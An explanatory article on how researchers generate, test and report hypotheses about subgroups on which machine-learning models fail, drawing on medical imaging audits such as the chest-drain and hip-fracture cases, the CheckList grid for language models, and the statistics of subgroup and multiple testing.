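# Finding the groups on which a model fails: how failure hypotheses are generated, tested and reported

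## How can a model with a good average fail a whole group?

A machine-learning model learns from examples to make predictions, such as whether a chest X-ray shows disease. Its developers usually judge it on a test set of cases with known answers that it did not see in training, and report one average score. A model can have a high average score and still do badly on one kind of patient, image or question. Researchers try to find such groups before the model does harm. Some start from what a doctor or engineer suspects, some use an algorithm to search the data, and some ask a language model to write down suspicions. Much of the best-documented work comes from medicine.

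A *slice*, or subgroup, is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as being aged 72 or over. A *failure subgroup* is a slice on which the model performs clearly worse than on the rest of the data. The *performance gap* is the difference between the model's error rate (or other score) in the slice and in a stated comparison group. Researchers have to state the comparison because they choose different ones. Many compare the slice with everyone else or with the whole test set, while *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the worst group's score from the best group's, which gives a bigger number. A *failure hypothesis* is a statement in words that the model underperforms on a named group, such as "this model misses collapsed lungs in patients who have no chest drain".

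### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a model reads scans from 10,000 patients and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 500 errors. Suppose also that 500 of the patients have an unusual form of the disease, and that the model is right on only 60% of those. That accounts for 200 errors. The other 300 fall among the remaining 9,500 patients, on whom the model is therefore 96.8% accurate. In one line:

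0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.968 ≈ 0.95

The model is right about 95% of patients overall, but 40% of its errors fall on a group that makes up only 5% of them. It is wrong about 40% of the patients in this group and roughly 3% of the others. Yet leaving this group out of the test would have raised the average by less than two points. A group that makes up 5% of a test set can lower the average by at most five points. A model that was wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else would also score 95%.

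In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a doctor and an AI system that each detect 95% of cancers. Most of the cancers are slow-growing, but 5% are a rare, aggressive type for which any delay shortens the patient's life. Doctors spend years learning to spot the aggressive type and suspect it on slight evidence. The model has learned "cancer" as a single category from data with very few aggressive cases, and nothing in its training reflects how much harm a miss would do. It could miss most of the aggressive cancers and still match the doctor's overall detection rate.

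The 95% in that story is the model's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flags. Medical studies also rely on the *AUC*, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

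The story is hypothetical, but Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) report real cases in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use the term *hidden stratification* for unlabelled subgroups within a labelled class on which a model performs differently without anyone noticing. For instance, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, and these look different on a scan. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) published a longer version with more experiments under the same title.

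Their main example uses CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. The team tested an existing neural network, which reproduced a well-known system for reading these images, on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Oakden-Rayner read through the model's mistakes and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed very often had no chest drain, the tube that doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. He then labelled the test images for drains, and the team scored cases with and without drains separately.

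The model's overall AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87, similar to earlier results, but it was 0.94 on images with a visible drain and only 0.77 on images without one. When the model flagged a collapsed lung, it was correct for 90% of the images with drains and 60% of those without. These percentages depend on how common collapsed lung is in each group as well as on the model.

A drain means that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung and begun to treat it, so an alert from a computer adds next to nothing. The patient without a drain may still be waiting for someone to notice, and an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model was therefore at its best where nobody needed it. By the study's count 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the easy cases dominated the headline number. (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World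 Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, count drains in 1,692 of 2,665 collapsed lungs in their test set from the same collection, or 63%, which is still a majority.)

The model may have done worse without drains because it learned a shortcut. Drains and collapsed lungs go together in the training data, so it could have learned to look for the drain. Another possible explanation is that untreated collapses are often small, and radiologists commonly miss those too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of small collapses may have widened the gap.

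A later experiment comes closer to separating reliance on the chest tube as a shortcut from the effect of how visible the lung collapse is. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, looked only at the smallest quarter of collapses, so that size varied much less. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of eight large pre-trained image models. With a chest tube in the picture, the best sensitivity was 0.967. Without one, every model did no better than guessing, and the best sensitivity reached only 0.720 after the researchers retrained the models in full. They also had models trace the outline of the collapse. The top-scoring system traced small collapses poorly in both groups, and slightly worse when a tube was present. If the collapses had simply been easier to see in patients with tubes, the outlines should have been better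 in that group, so this result points to the shortcut.

The gap has appeared in other studies, but not in every model. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets and found the same pattern. Two data science students labelled the drains in one of the datasets. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six models that learn from images paired with text, and five did better when a drain was visible. But when Pedersen and colleagues trained a classifier on top of one of those six, its AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). Some of their drain labels came from another algorithm and were unreliable.

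Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, found no such loss in a commercial product, which detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.986 when there was no drain and 0.981 overall. Its developers had trained it to recognise 124 findings, including drains, which may be why it did not confuse the tube with the disease. Most of the authors worked for the vendor (Oakden-Rayner, also an author, did not), and the test included only 65 ordinary collapsed lungs without a drain, but the study is still a fair counterexample. The gap depends on the particular model and the data behind it, so somebody has to check each new model.

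### From guessing to searching

Oakden-Rayner found the drain problem by examining the model's errors, a method the team calls error auditing. It is one of three approaches the team tried, which differ in how much a person has to suspect beforehand.

The most deliberate method is to label the subclasses in advance, which is called "schema completion". Experts list the varieties of a disease that might matter, label the test cases by variety, and score the model on each. The team did this for a model that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays, a task that auditors later examined in more depth. The model looked nearly perfect overall, with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 0.981 across 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 0.911 on cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone, and 0.900 on subtle fractures. It therefore missed about one subtle fracture in ten, compared with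 about one fracture in fifty overall. Both drops in sensitivity were statistically significant, although the test set had only 38 subtle fractures and 81 cervical ones. The differences in AUC were not significant.

This approach can find only what the experts thought to list, and the lists get long. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon point to a skin-cancer dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, whose creators tested their model on three broad ones. Testing every category properly would take more data than training the model did. They recommend testing only the subclasses that are medically dangerous and on which the model is likely to fail. In their experience, the model is likely to fail on subclasses that are rare, badly labelled or hard to see.

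An auditor who reads through a model's errors doesn't need a list of groups to check, and can find a failure that nobody would have thought to list. But the auditor has to spot the pattern by eye, in a set of images small enough to look through. A rare subgroup might appear only once in that set and look like a chance error.

In the remaining approach, an algorithm groups the examples before a person inspects them. It uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an image or text, with similar items given similar numbers. A neural network computes this list internally just before it gives its answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the embeddings of all the test images in a class using k-means, a standard method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by closeness. They ran it with two, three, four and five clusters. Each time, among clusters of more than 100 images,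 they picked the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart, then checked what the images in each cluster had in common.

The clustering worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. It did not work well on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Images with metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and images with worn joints made up 12% and 8%, even though the model did far better on images with implants than on those with worn joints.

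The researchers already knew about the drains when they ran the clustering, so they showed only that an algorithm can recover a known group, which is easier than recognising an unknown one. Each cluster also had to contain at least 100 images, so a group as small as the 38 subtle hip fractures could not have formed its own cluster. Newer methods replace k-means with more elaborate clustering, but a person still has to look at the images in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

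### What makes a finding useful

Even when a failing group is found, it can be hard to describe. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that detects enlarged hearts with 87% accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on patients' recorded data, such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, and from 61% to 92% across 15 groups found by a clustering algorithm. In the worst group, the model flagged nearly everyone, sick or healthy. But the only trait the researchers could find to describe its members was that the model tended to call them positive, and the algorithm had already used the model's predictions to form the groups. Their descriptions of several other groups include the word "unknown". Such descriptions don't tell a doctor which patients to watch for or a developer what data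 to collect, whereas anyone with the X-ray can check a description like "collapsed lung, no drain".

The gap also has to be real, because almost any way of dividing the data will produce some gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a model on only the broad classes and found that its accuracy on some narrow classes was more than 30 points below its accuracy on the broad class. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random and measured again, the variance in accuracy between groups fell by 66% on average. Most of the original variance therefore reflected real differences, but the random groups still showed about a third as much.

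To produce a gap on purpose, researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training photographs. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

A gap that is real and can be described may still not matter. On the bone and joint X-rays, the model's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for worn joints, a drop of 0.15. For collapsed lungs, the score without drains was only 0.10 below the overall score, but that drop affects people who have not yet been treated. The researchers thought the larger drop for worn joints was unlikely to matter in the clinic, because worn joints are rarely a surprise and rarely lead to sudden complications. Radiologists often do not report them, which is probably why the labels were so poor and the model learned so little.

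## How do experts decide which groups to suspect?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could set aside the gap on worn joints because they knew which findings change a patient's treatment. Most handwritten failure hypotheses come from the same kind of knowledge. An expert considers the model's purpose and training data, then names groups on which it might do badly before anyone has measured its performance on them.

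### Where suspicions come from

The easiest groups to suspect are the ones a study already records. Almost every medical study includes a table of its patients' ages, sexes, ethnicities and other illnesses, and anyone with those columns can score the model on each group with very little extra work. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example from an earlier evaluation of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Across ten datasets from different places and clinics, the system's AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.984, and its specificity, the share of eyes without serious disease that it correctly cleared, ranged from 73% to 92%.

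The more columns a dataset has, the more groups an expert can check. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration advise developers to record details such as family history, the reason for the exam, the size of the lesion and the make of the scanner. They also want test sets to include enough patients from the relevant subgroups.

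A gap between two rows of the table doesn't show what caused it, though. If older patients tend to have fractures that are harder to see, a model may score worse on them because of the fractures rather than their age. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that equal scores can also mislead when the data reflect real disparities between groups, and advises evaluators to state their causal assumptions.

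Other suspicions require knowing the task. Doctors treat many non-infectious skin conditions with steroid creams, which often make an infection worse. A dermatologist would therefore want separate scores for infectious and non-infectious conditions, even if the model's average score is high.

An expert can also look for groups with few examples in the training data. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) quote an engineer working on automated essay scoring who said that high-scoring essays by African American students were very rare in the data. A model trained on so few such essays may well score them too low.

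Finally, experts draw on known failures of other models. Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and a skin-cancer model can learn to rely on the ink. Researchers misled a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays by changing the position of the shoulders and the letters that mark left and right. Anyone who has read about these shortcuts can suspect them in the next model. Experts can also use reports of harm to patients, complaints from users and published problems with similar products.

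### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues organised these sources of suspicion into a five-stage procedure that a developer or a hospital can follow. They adapted it from a framework that Raji and colleagues designed for companies auditing their own AI systems.

The first is *scoping*, where the auditors write down what the system is for and what good it should do. A hip-fracture model, for example, should find breaks in the upper thigh bone so that patients get a bed and an operation sooner. The auditors also name any outcomes that should never happen, comparable in severity to operating on the wrong limb.

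In the *mapping* stage, the auditors work out which people and data they need, then carry out a *failure modes and effects analysis*, an engineering method for foreseeing how a process could go wrong. They trace the path from taking the image to treating the patient. At each step they ask what could fail, what earlier conditions would make the failure more likely, and what would happen to the patient. They list the important subgroups and any unusual kinds of image at this stage.

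The list can easily become too long to test, so the auditors rank the risks with a *risk priority number*. It combines scores for severity (how much harm the failure would do), occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how well existing checks would catch it before it did harm). Auditors of a hip-fracture model scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4:

| Score | Severity | Occurrence |
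|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor: no injury, and nobody needs to intervene | Remote: at most once in six months |
| 4 | Catastrophic: could cause injury or death, and extreme loss of trust | Frequent: several times a day |

They left out detection because staff could not easily have caught most of the failures, so nearly every risk would have received the same score.

The number is useful only for ranking, which helps auditors decide which groups are worth labelling. Liu and colleagues don't specify a formula, but engineers commonly multiply the scores. Multiplying gives 4 both for a failure that could kill a patient but happens at most twice a year (4 × 1) and for a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4). The scores are also subjective. Liu and colleagues therefore warn auditors against treating the number as a measure of safety or using it to set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

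Next, the auditors *collect documents* and data: earlier evaluations, a description of the model, and a datasheet, which explains how the makers of a dataset gathered and labelled it. A datasheet can show which patients are scarce in the training data. The auditors rarely need the training images, because a model can make almost no errors on those and still fail on new patients.

In the *testing* stage, the auditors score the model on subgroups, which they choose in different ways:

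- *Patient-specific subgroups* come from the columns of the patient table, such as age or sex.
- *Task-specific subgroups* come from the risk analysis. Examples are X-rays with a chest drain, or images from one type of scanner. Often nobody has labelled these, so somebody has to go through the images.
- *Subgroups found by reading errors* come last, through the same error auditing that exposed the chest-drain problem. The auditors compare the mistakes with cases the model got right, and if they see a pattern, they label the rest of the test set for it.

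Auditors may also try to make the model fail by altering images or gathering especially difficult ones. Liu and colleagues treat a performance gap in a subgroup as a lead to confirm in a larger sample, not as a test of a hypothesis.

The last stage is *reflection*, in which the auditors decide what to do and write a summary report. Developers can retrain the model on more examples of the failing group or change the score at which the model raises an alarm. A hospital can have a person check the group's cases, exclude the group from the model's use, or stop using the model. Excluding a group works only if staff can recognise its members before the model processes the image, and it may leave those patients with worse care than everyone else.

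### What the hip-fracture audit found

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tried the procedure on a model trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They tested the model on 400 more images from the same hospital, half of them with fractures. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, outperforming the five radiologists who read the same images.

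The team first scored the groups it had chosen in advance. Age and sex came from the patient table, and a radiologist had drawn up a list of fracture types. Some of the results were:

| Group | Images | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Men | 160 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| Women | 240 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
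| Fractures in the neck of the thigh bone | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

The auditors saw nothing alarming in these results. The model scored below the radiologists on only one group from either list, subtle fractures, and that group had just nine fractures.

Then a radiologist read through the model's errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones or joints. The team labeled every such case in the 400 images and found six. These patients had either Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal renewal of bone, or a badly deformed head of the thigh bone. The model was wrong on 50% of these six cases, compared with 2.5% of all the images.

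The model made three errors in six cases, so its true error rate for this group could plausibly lie anywhere between about 12% and 88%. The auditors had also singled out this group because they saw errors in it, which tends to exaggerate the rate. They ran no significance tests and presented the result as a possible danger to follow up. It is still a good lead, because it is easy to see why abnormal bone might confuse a model that looks for breaks in normal bone.

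The radiologist's list did not include this group because it was a list of fracture types, and Paget's disease is a bone condition that can be present without a fracture. One of the three errors was a false alarm on a hip with no fracture, which no list of fracture types could have covered.

The model also missed a fracture that a doctor would easily spot, because the pieces of bone had clearly moved apart. Heat maps showing which parts of the image influenced the model suggested that it relied on the inner edge of the bone, where doctors look for a smooth curve called Shenton's line. The auditors proposed that displaced pieces might sometimes line up to form a false curve. This failure hypothesis has a justification, but it rests on a single image and on a kind of heat map with known flaws.

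The team also tested the model on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The model still ranked the images well, with an AUC that barely changed, at 0.980. But with the same cut-off for raising an alarm, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the model missed a quarter of the fractures. Changing the cut-off raised sensitivity to 97.4% but produced more false alarms. The hospital itself is therefore a group worth suspecting, and comparing AUCs alone would not have revealed this.

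The team had no records of race or ethnicity for its Australian patients, so it could not check the obvious suspicion that the model performs worse for some racial or ethnic groups.

In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, Oakden-Rayner says only the audit detected the failures on abnormal bones and an obvious fracture. The college of radiologists in Australia and New Zealand was by then adding audits to its practice standards.

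### A grid for testing language

Sentences don't come with a table of attributes as patients do, so developers of language software need another way to decide what to suspect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) offers a grid called CheckList to help them think of possible failures. Its rows are ten abilities that most language tasks need, including vocabulary, handling typing errors, understanding negation and tracking the order of events, and its columns are three types of test.

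A *minimum functionality test* uses simple sentences with known answers. For instance, a program that classifies text as positive or negative should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something that should make no difference, such as the name of a city in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the answer stays the same. In a *directional expectation test*, the change should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive. The last two tests need no labelled data, because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change.

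CheckList also lets testers turn one sentence into many. For example, they can replace the negation, the verb and the noun in "I didn't love the food" with blanks, and the software fills the blanks with every combination of words from given lists. A tester who suspects that a model fails on a group can therefore generate examples from that group instead of searching a dataset for them.

In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues used the grid to test versions, now outdated, of commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rated the sentiment of text. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the products failed 90% to 100% of the tests. Google's product changed its rating in 21% of cases when the testers swapped one place name for another. BERT, a research model of the time, was right on 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in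 its standard validation data, yet failed 85% of the tests with the negation at the end. Scoring the slice "sentences with a negation" would have missed this failure because the slice was too broad.

Some suspicions concerned stereotypes. The researchers gave a question-answering model statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman 3% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time when the man was the secretary, and wrongly chose the man 4% of the time when the woman was.

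The grid helped other people come up with suspicions too. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment product thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about, although they had already tested the product extensively and customers were using it. Ribeiro and colleagues then gave 18 people two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing:

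| Help given | Tests written | Abilities covered | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List of abilities and templates | 13.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The numbers are averages for groups of six. Participants rated the severity of each bug themselves, although a separate rater gave almost the same totals. Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list alone. The participants had experience in the field, but without a prompt they did not think of testing negation or the order of events.

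Later work let users choose the groups themselves. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) extends this to leaderboards, the public rankings of language models, by letting users set their own priorities and compare many models on them. Such a tool helps users check a suspicion faster, but they still have to come up with it themselves.

### Hunches in industry

Most companies have no procedure or grid to follow for fairness audits, according to Holstein and colleagues, who interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. Some teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong and then tested for it. A manager in web search said the team suspects a bias and then looks for it manually, but had found stranger problems by accident.

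The groups a team suspects depend on who is on the team. One developer's image-captioning product kept misidentifying famous people from certain countries. The developer would have recognised Beyoncé, but nobody on the team knew what these celebrities looked like, so they struggled to collect the right photographs. A technical director pointed out that people tend to start with ethnicity and gender, although the group that matters for an essay-scoring program might be students writing in a second language.

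In the survey, 62% of those asked said that help in identifying relevant groups would be very or extremely useful. About half (51%) said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. Among those whose teams had never found a fairness problem, 80% suspected they had missed some. The researchers had deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and thought their interviewees might be unusually motivated, so practice elsewhere may well have been weaker.

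Newer studies suggest that the habit has lasted. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) cites further research in which practitioners had trouble deciding which demographic groups to focus on. For *Divisi* (2025), Sivaraman, Li and Perer interviewed three specialists in subgroup analysis, who all relied mainly on what they already knew and on improvised charts. One specialist's team was studying disparities in medical records with thousands of diagnosis codes, so it read the literature and kept the codes already known to show disparities. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it cannot reveal a disparity that nobody has reported. Three interviews are a small sample, although all three people did this work professionally.

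Even a group that someone has thought of may not be evaluated separately. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators tend to drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Groups quickly become small when evaluators combine traits. For example, a dataset with many women and many people over 80 may contain very few women over 80 from a particular minority.

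### What a guess can reach

Many expert guesses take almost no effort to check because the dataset already has the columns needed. Error rates don't measure harm, but experts can consider it and focus the search on failures that would hurt someone. The groups they name are also easy to act on. If a larger study confirms the problem with Paget's disease, for example, a hospital can send patients with that diagnosis straight to a radiologist.

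Checking a group takes far more work when it needs new labels. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) accepts that exhaustive labelling and auditing take a lot of time, but argues that no other reliable methods were available. By the same reasoning, she considers it indefensible to skip demographic groups when the information is already recorded.

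The main limit is that experts can't label a group they haven't thought of, and more time and money would not change that. Reading the errors helps only when a group is common enough to form a pattern, and the hip-fracture auditors had six cases of abnormal bone among 400 images.

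## How is a suspicion checked against data, and what changes when many are checked?

The hip-fracture auditors had a plausible suspicion about abnormal bones but only six cases to check it on. With a few hundred, they could have tested it with a short calculation. The same calculation applies when someone checks fifty suspicions, but a striking result is then weaker evidence, because chance alone will make some of the fifty groups look bad.

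### From a sentence to a test

A failure hypothesis such as "the model underperforms on elderly patients" leaves "elderly" undefined. *Operationalisation* means turning the words into a rule for which data points belong to the group. One example in *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule "age 72 or over".

The tester should fix the rule that defines the group before looking at the model's errors. Someone who tries age cutoffs of 65, 70, 72 and 80 and keeps the one with the largest gap has run four tests and reported one. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes a similar case in medicine. Researchers testing the drug piracetam had planned to look separately at stroke patients who received it within six hours, and found no benefit. They then reported that patients treated within seven hours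 showed a hint of benefit, though it was not statistically significant. A second trial tested the drug in the seven-hour group, but it stopped early because success looked unlikely, and its results were never published.

The choice of score matters too. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, software for subgroup testing in medical imaging, and warn that some common scores mislead when groups differ in size or in how common the disease is. Precision, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, tends to be higher where the disease is more common, even if the model separates sick from healthy equally well. AUC doesn't have this problem. In their test of a skin-cancer model, accuracy differed significantly between groups but AUC did not, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. Bissoto and colleagues likewise found significant differences in accuracy in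 11 of their 15 discovered groups, but in AUC in only one. Sensitivity also differed in seven of the groups, though, so disease frequency can't explain all the differences.

AUC can also hide failures. In a second test, on chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen measured how often the model avoided calling an ill patient healthy. That rate differed significantly between racial groups, while AUC did not. As with the hip-fracture model at Stanford, the problem was the cut-off rather than the ranking, so testers who care about patient outcomes need to measure performance at the cut-off the clinic will use.

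The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. A little algebra connects a slice's gap from the whole dataset, which Rauba and colleagues use, with its gap from everyone outside the slice, which Bissoto and colleagues use. Let *w* be the slice's share of the data, *e*₁ the error rate inside it and *e*₀ the error rate outside it. The error rate of the whole is *w*·*e*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*e*₀, so:

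gap from the whole = *e*₁ − [*w*·*e*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*e*₀] = (1 − *w*) × (*e*₁ − *e*₀) = (1 − *w*) × gap from the rest

The gap between a slice and the whole dataset is almost equal to the gap between the slice and the rest of the data when the slice holds 5% of the data, but only half as large when it holds half. If one gap is zero, so is the other, so both comparisons test the same hypothesis. Comparing with the rest is simpler because no patient appears in both groups.

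Sutariya and Petersen use a third comparison for groups with several traits. They compare women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25, which leaves out young men and older women. This keeps the number of tests low, but the gap mixes the effect of sex with that of age. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* also proposes reweighting the data when groups differ in some other way that affects difficulty, so that they resemble each other in that respect.

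### One hypothesis, worked through

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 2,000 patients and suspects that it does worse on older ones. The model errs on 54 of the 300 older patients (18%) and on 146 of the other 1,700 (8.6%). The error rate for older patients is therefore 9.4 percentage points above the rate for the others, and 8 points above the overall rate of 10%. The second gap is 0.85 times the first because the other patients make up 85% of the total.

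Could a gap of 9.4 points be luck? Assume for the moment that age makes no difference and that every patient has the same 10% chance of an error. Two groups of these sizes would still rarely have identical error rates. The *standard error* measures how far apart chance typically pushes them:

√(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/300 + 1/1,700)) ≈ 0.0188, or 1.88 points

Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives *z* = 9.4 / 1.88 ≈ 5.0. A *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if there were no real difference. For a *z* of 5.0, the p-value is less than one in a million. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which requires a *z* of at least about 1.96.

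The p-value doesn't measure how large the gap is, so the tester should also report a *confidence interval*. Here the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4.9 to 14.0 points. If the hospital repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true gap. The model is almost certainly worse on older patients, but the gap could be about five points or about fourteen.

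A rarer group in the same data has 30 patients and 5 errors, an error rate of 16.7%, nearly as high as that of the older patients. The other 1,970 patients have 195 errors, or 9.9%, so the gap is 6.8 points. But the standard error is now 5.5 points because the group is so small, and *z* is only about 1.2. The p-value is roughly 0.2. The interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +20 points, so the model might be slightly better on this group than on everyone else, or it might be wrong three times as often.

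The second test has too little *power*, the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size. If the true error rates were 18% in the group and 8.6% outside it, as observed for the older patients, the test would detect the gap more than 99% of the time with 300 patients in the group, but a little less than half of the time with 30. The hospital would need roughly 90 patients in the group to reach 80% power, the level researchers usually aim for. Adding more patients from outside the group would hardly help, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the 30 inside it.

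Groups this small are common. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two kinds of model separate patients in clinical subgroups. Only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients for adequate power, and the largest estimated difference was in a subgroup with very uncertain estimates. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a model that reads heart ultrasounds scored higher on white patients than on Black or Asian patients, as the researchers had expected, but they had too few non-white patients to show that the difference was more than chance. Neither they nor the hospital in the example can conclude that the model is safe for the small group, because a non-significant result with a wide interval doesn't rule out a real difference.

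The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 30 cases were scans of only six people, the uncertainty would be much larger than the formula gives.

### Many hypotheses at once

*Multiple testing* means checking many hypotheses on the same data, so that some look true by chance. If a hospital tests 100 groups at the 0.05 level and the model does equally well on all of them, the hospital should expect about five false alarms. The chance of at least one false alarm in *m* independent tests is 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is 54% for 15 tests and over 99% for 100. Rauba and colleagues point out that an algorithm searching for bad slices in effect runs a test on every slice it examines, and they argue that knowledge of the context can reduce the number of tests.

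The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 hypotheses, a p-value must be below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, however the groups overlap. The result for the 300 older patients would pass even if the hospital had tested tens of thousands of groups. But the power to detect the same true gap in a group of 90 would fall from about 80% to under 40%. Sutariya and Petersen use a slightly more lenient version, *Holm–Bonferroni*, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

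Many auditors would accept a few false alarms in exchange for finding more of the real failures. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is designed to limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of false findings among everything the auditor flags, averaged over repeated audits. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *r* with *r* × *q*/*m*, where *q* is the limit on the false discovery rate and *m* is the number of groups tested. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and flags that group and every group ranked before it.

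Take ten invented hypotheses with *q* = 0.05. The five smallest p-values are:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.005) | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 | No |

The other five are all above 0.2. The auditor would flag five groups without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and one with Bonferroni. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same steps to groups on which a model may perform unfairly. Its proof that the procedure limits false flags assumes that no group is vanishingly small and that the auditor knows the reference score in advance.

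*Permutation tests* use repeated random shuffling instead of a formula for the standard error. The tester keeps the model's errors fixed and shuffles the labels that say who is in the group. For the older patients, this means picking 300 of the 2,000 at random, many times, and counting the errors in each draw. A typical draw would contain about 30 errors, and almost none would contain as many as 54. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the real one. Because the method needs no special formula, it works for AUC and other complicated scores.

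Shuffling can also test many groups together. In the *max-T* method, the tester shuffles the errors across patients, recalculates the gap for every group and records only the largest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the largest gap tends to be by chance. An observed gap passes if it is larger than 95% of these recorded gaps. Each shuffle keeps the groups intact, so the method accounts for overlap between them, whereas Bonferroni counts two groups as two full tests even if they share nearly all their members.

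### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on each of 20 separate groups, and a tester has 30 patients from each. By chance, the worst group will show an error rate of about 21% on average, more than double its true rate. The exaggeration comes from picking the highest of the 20 rates and treating it as that group's true rate, even though the tester measured each group correctly.

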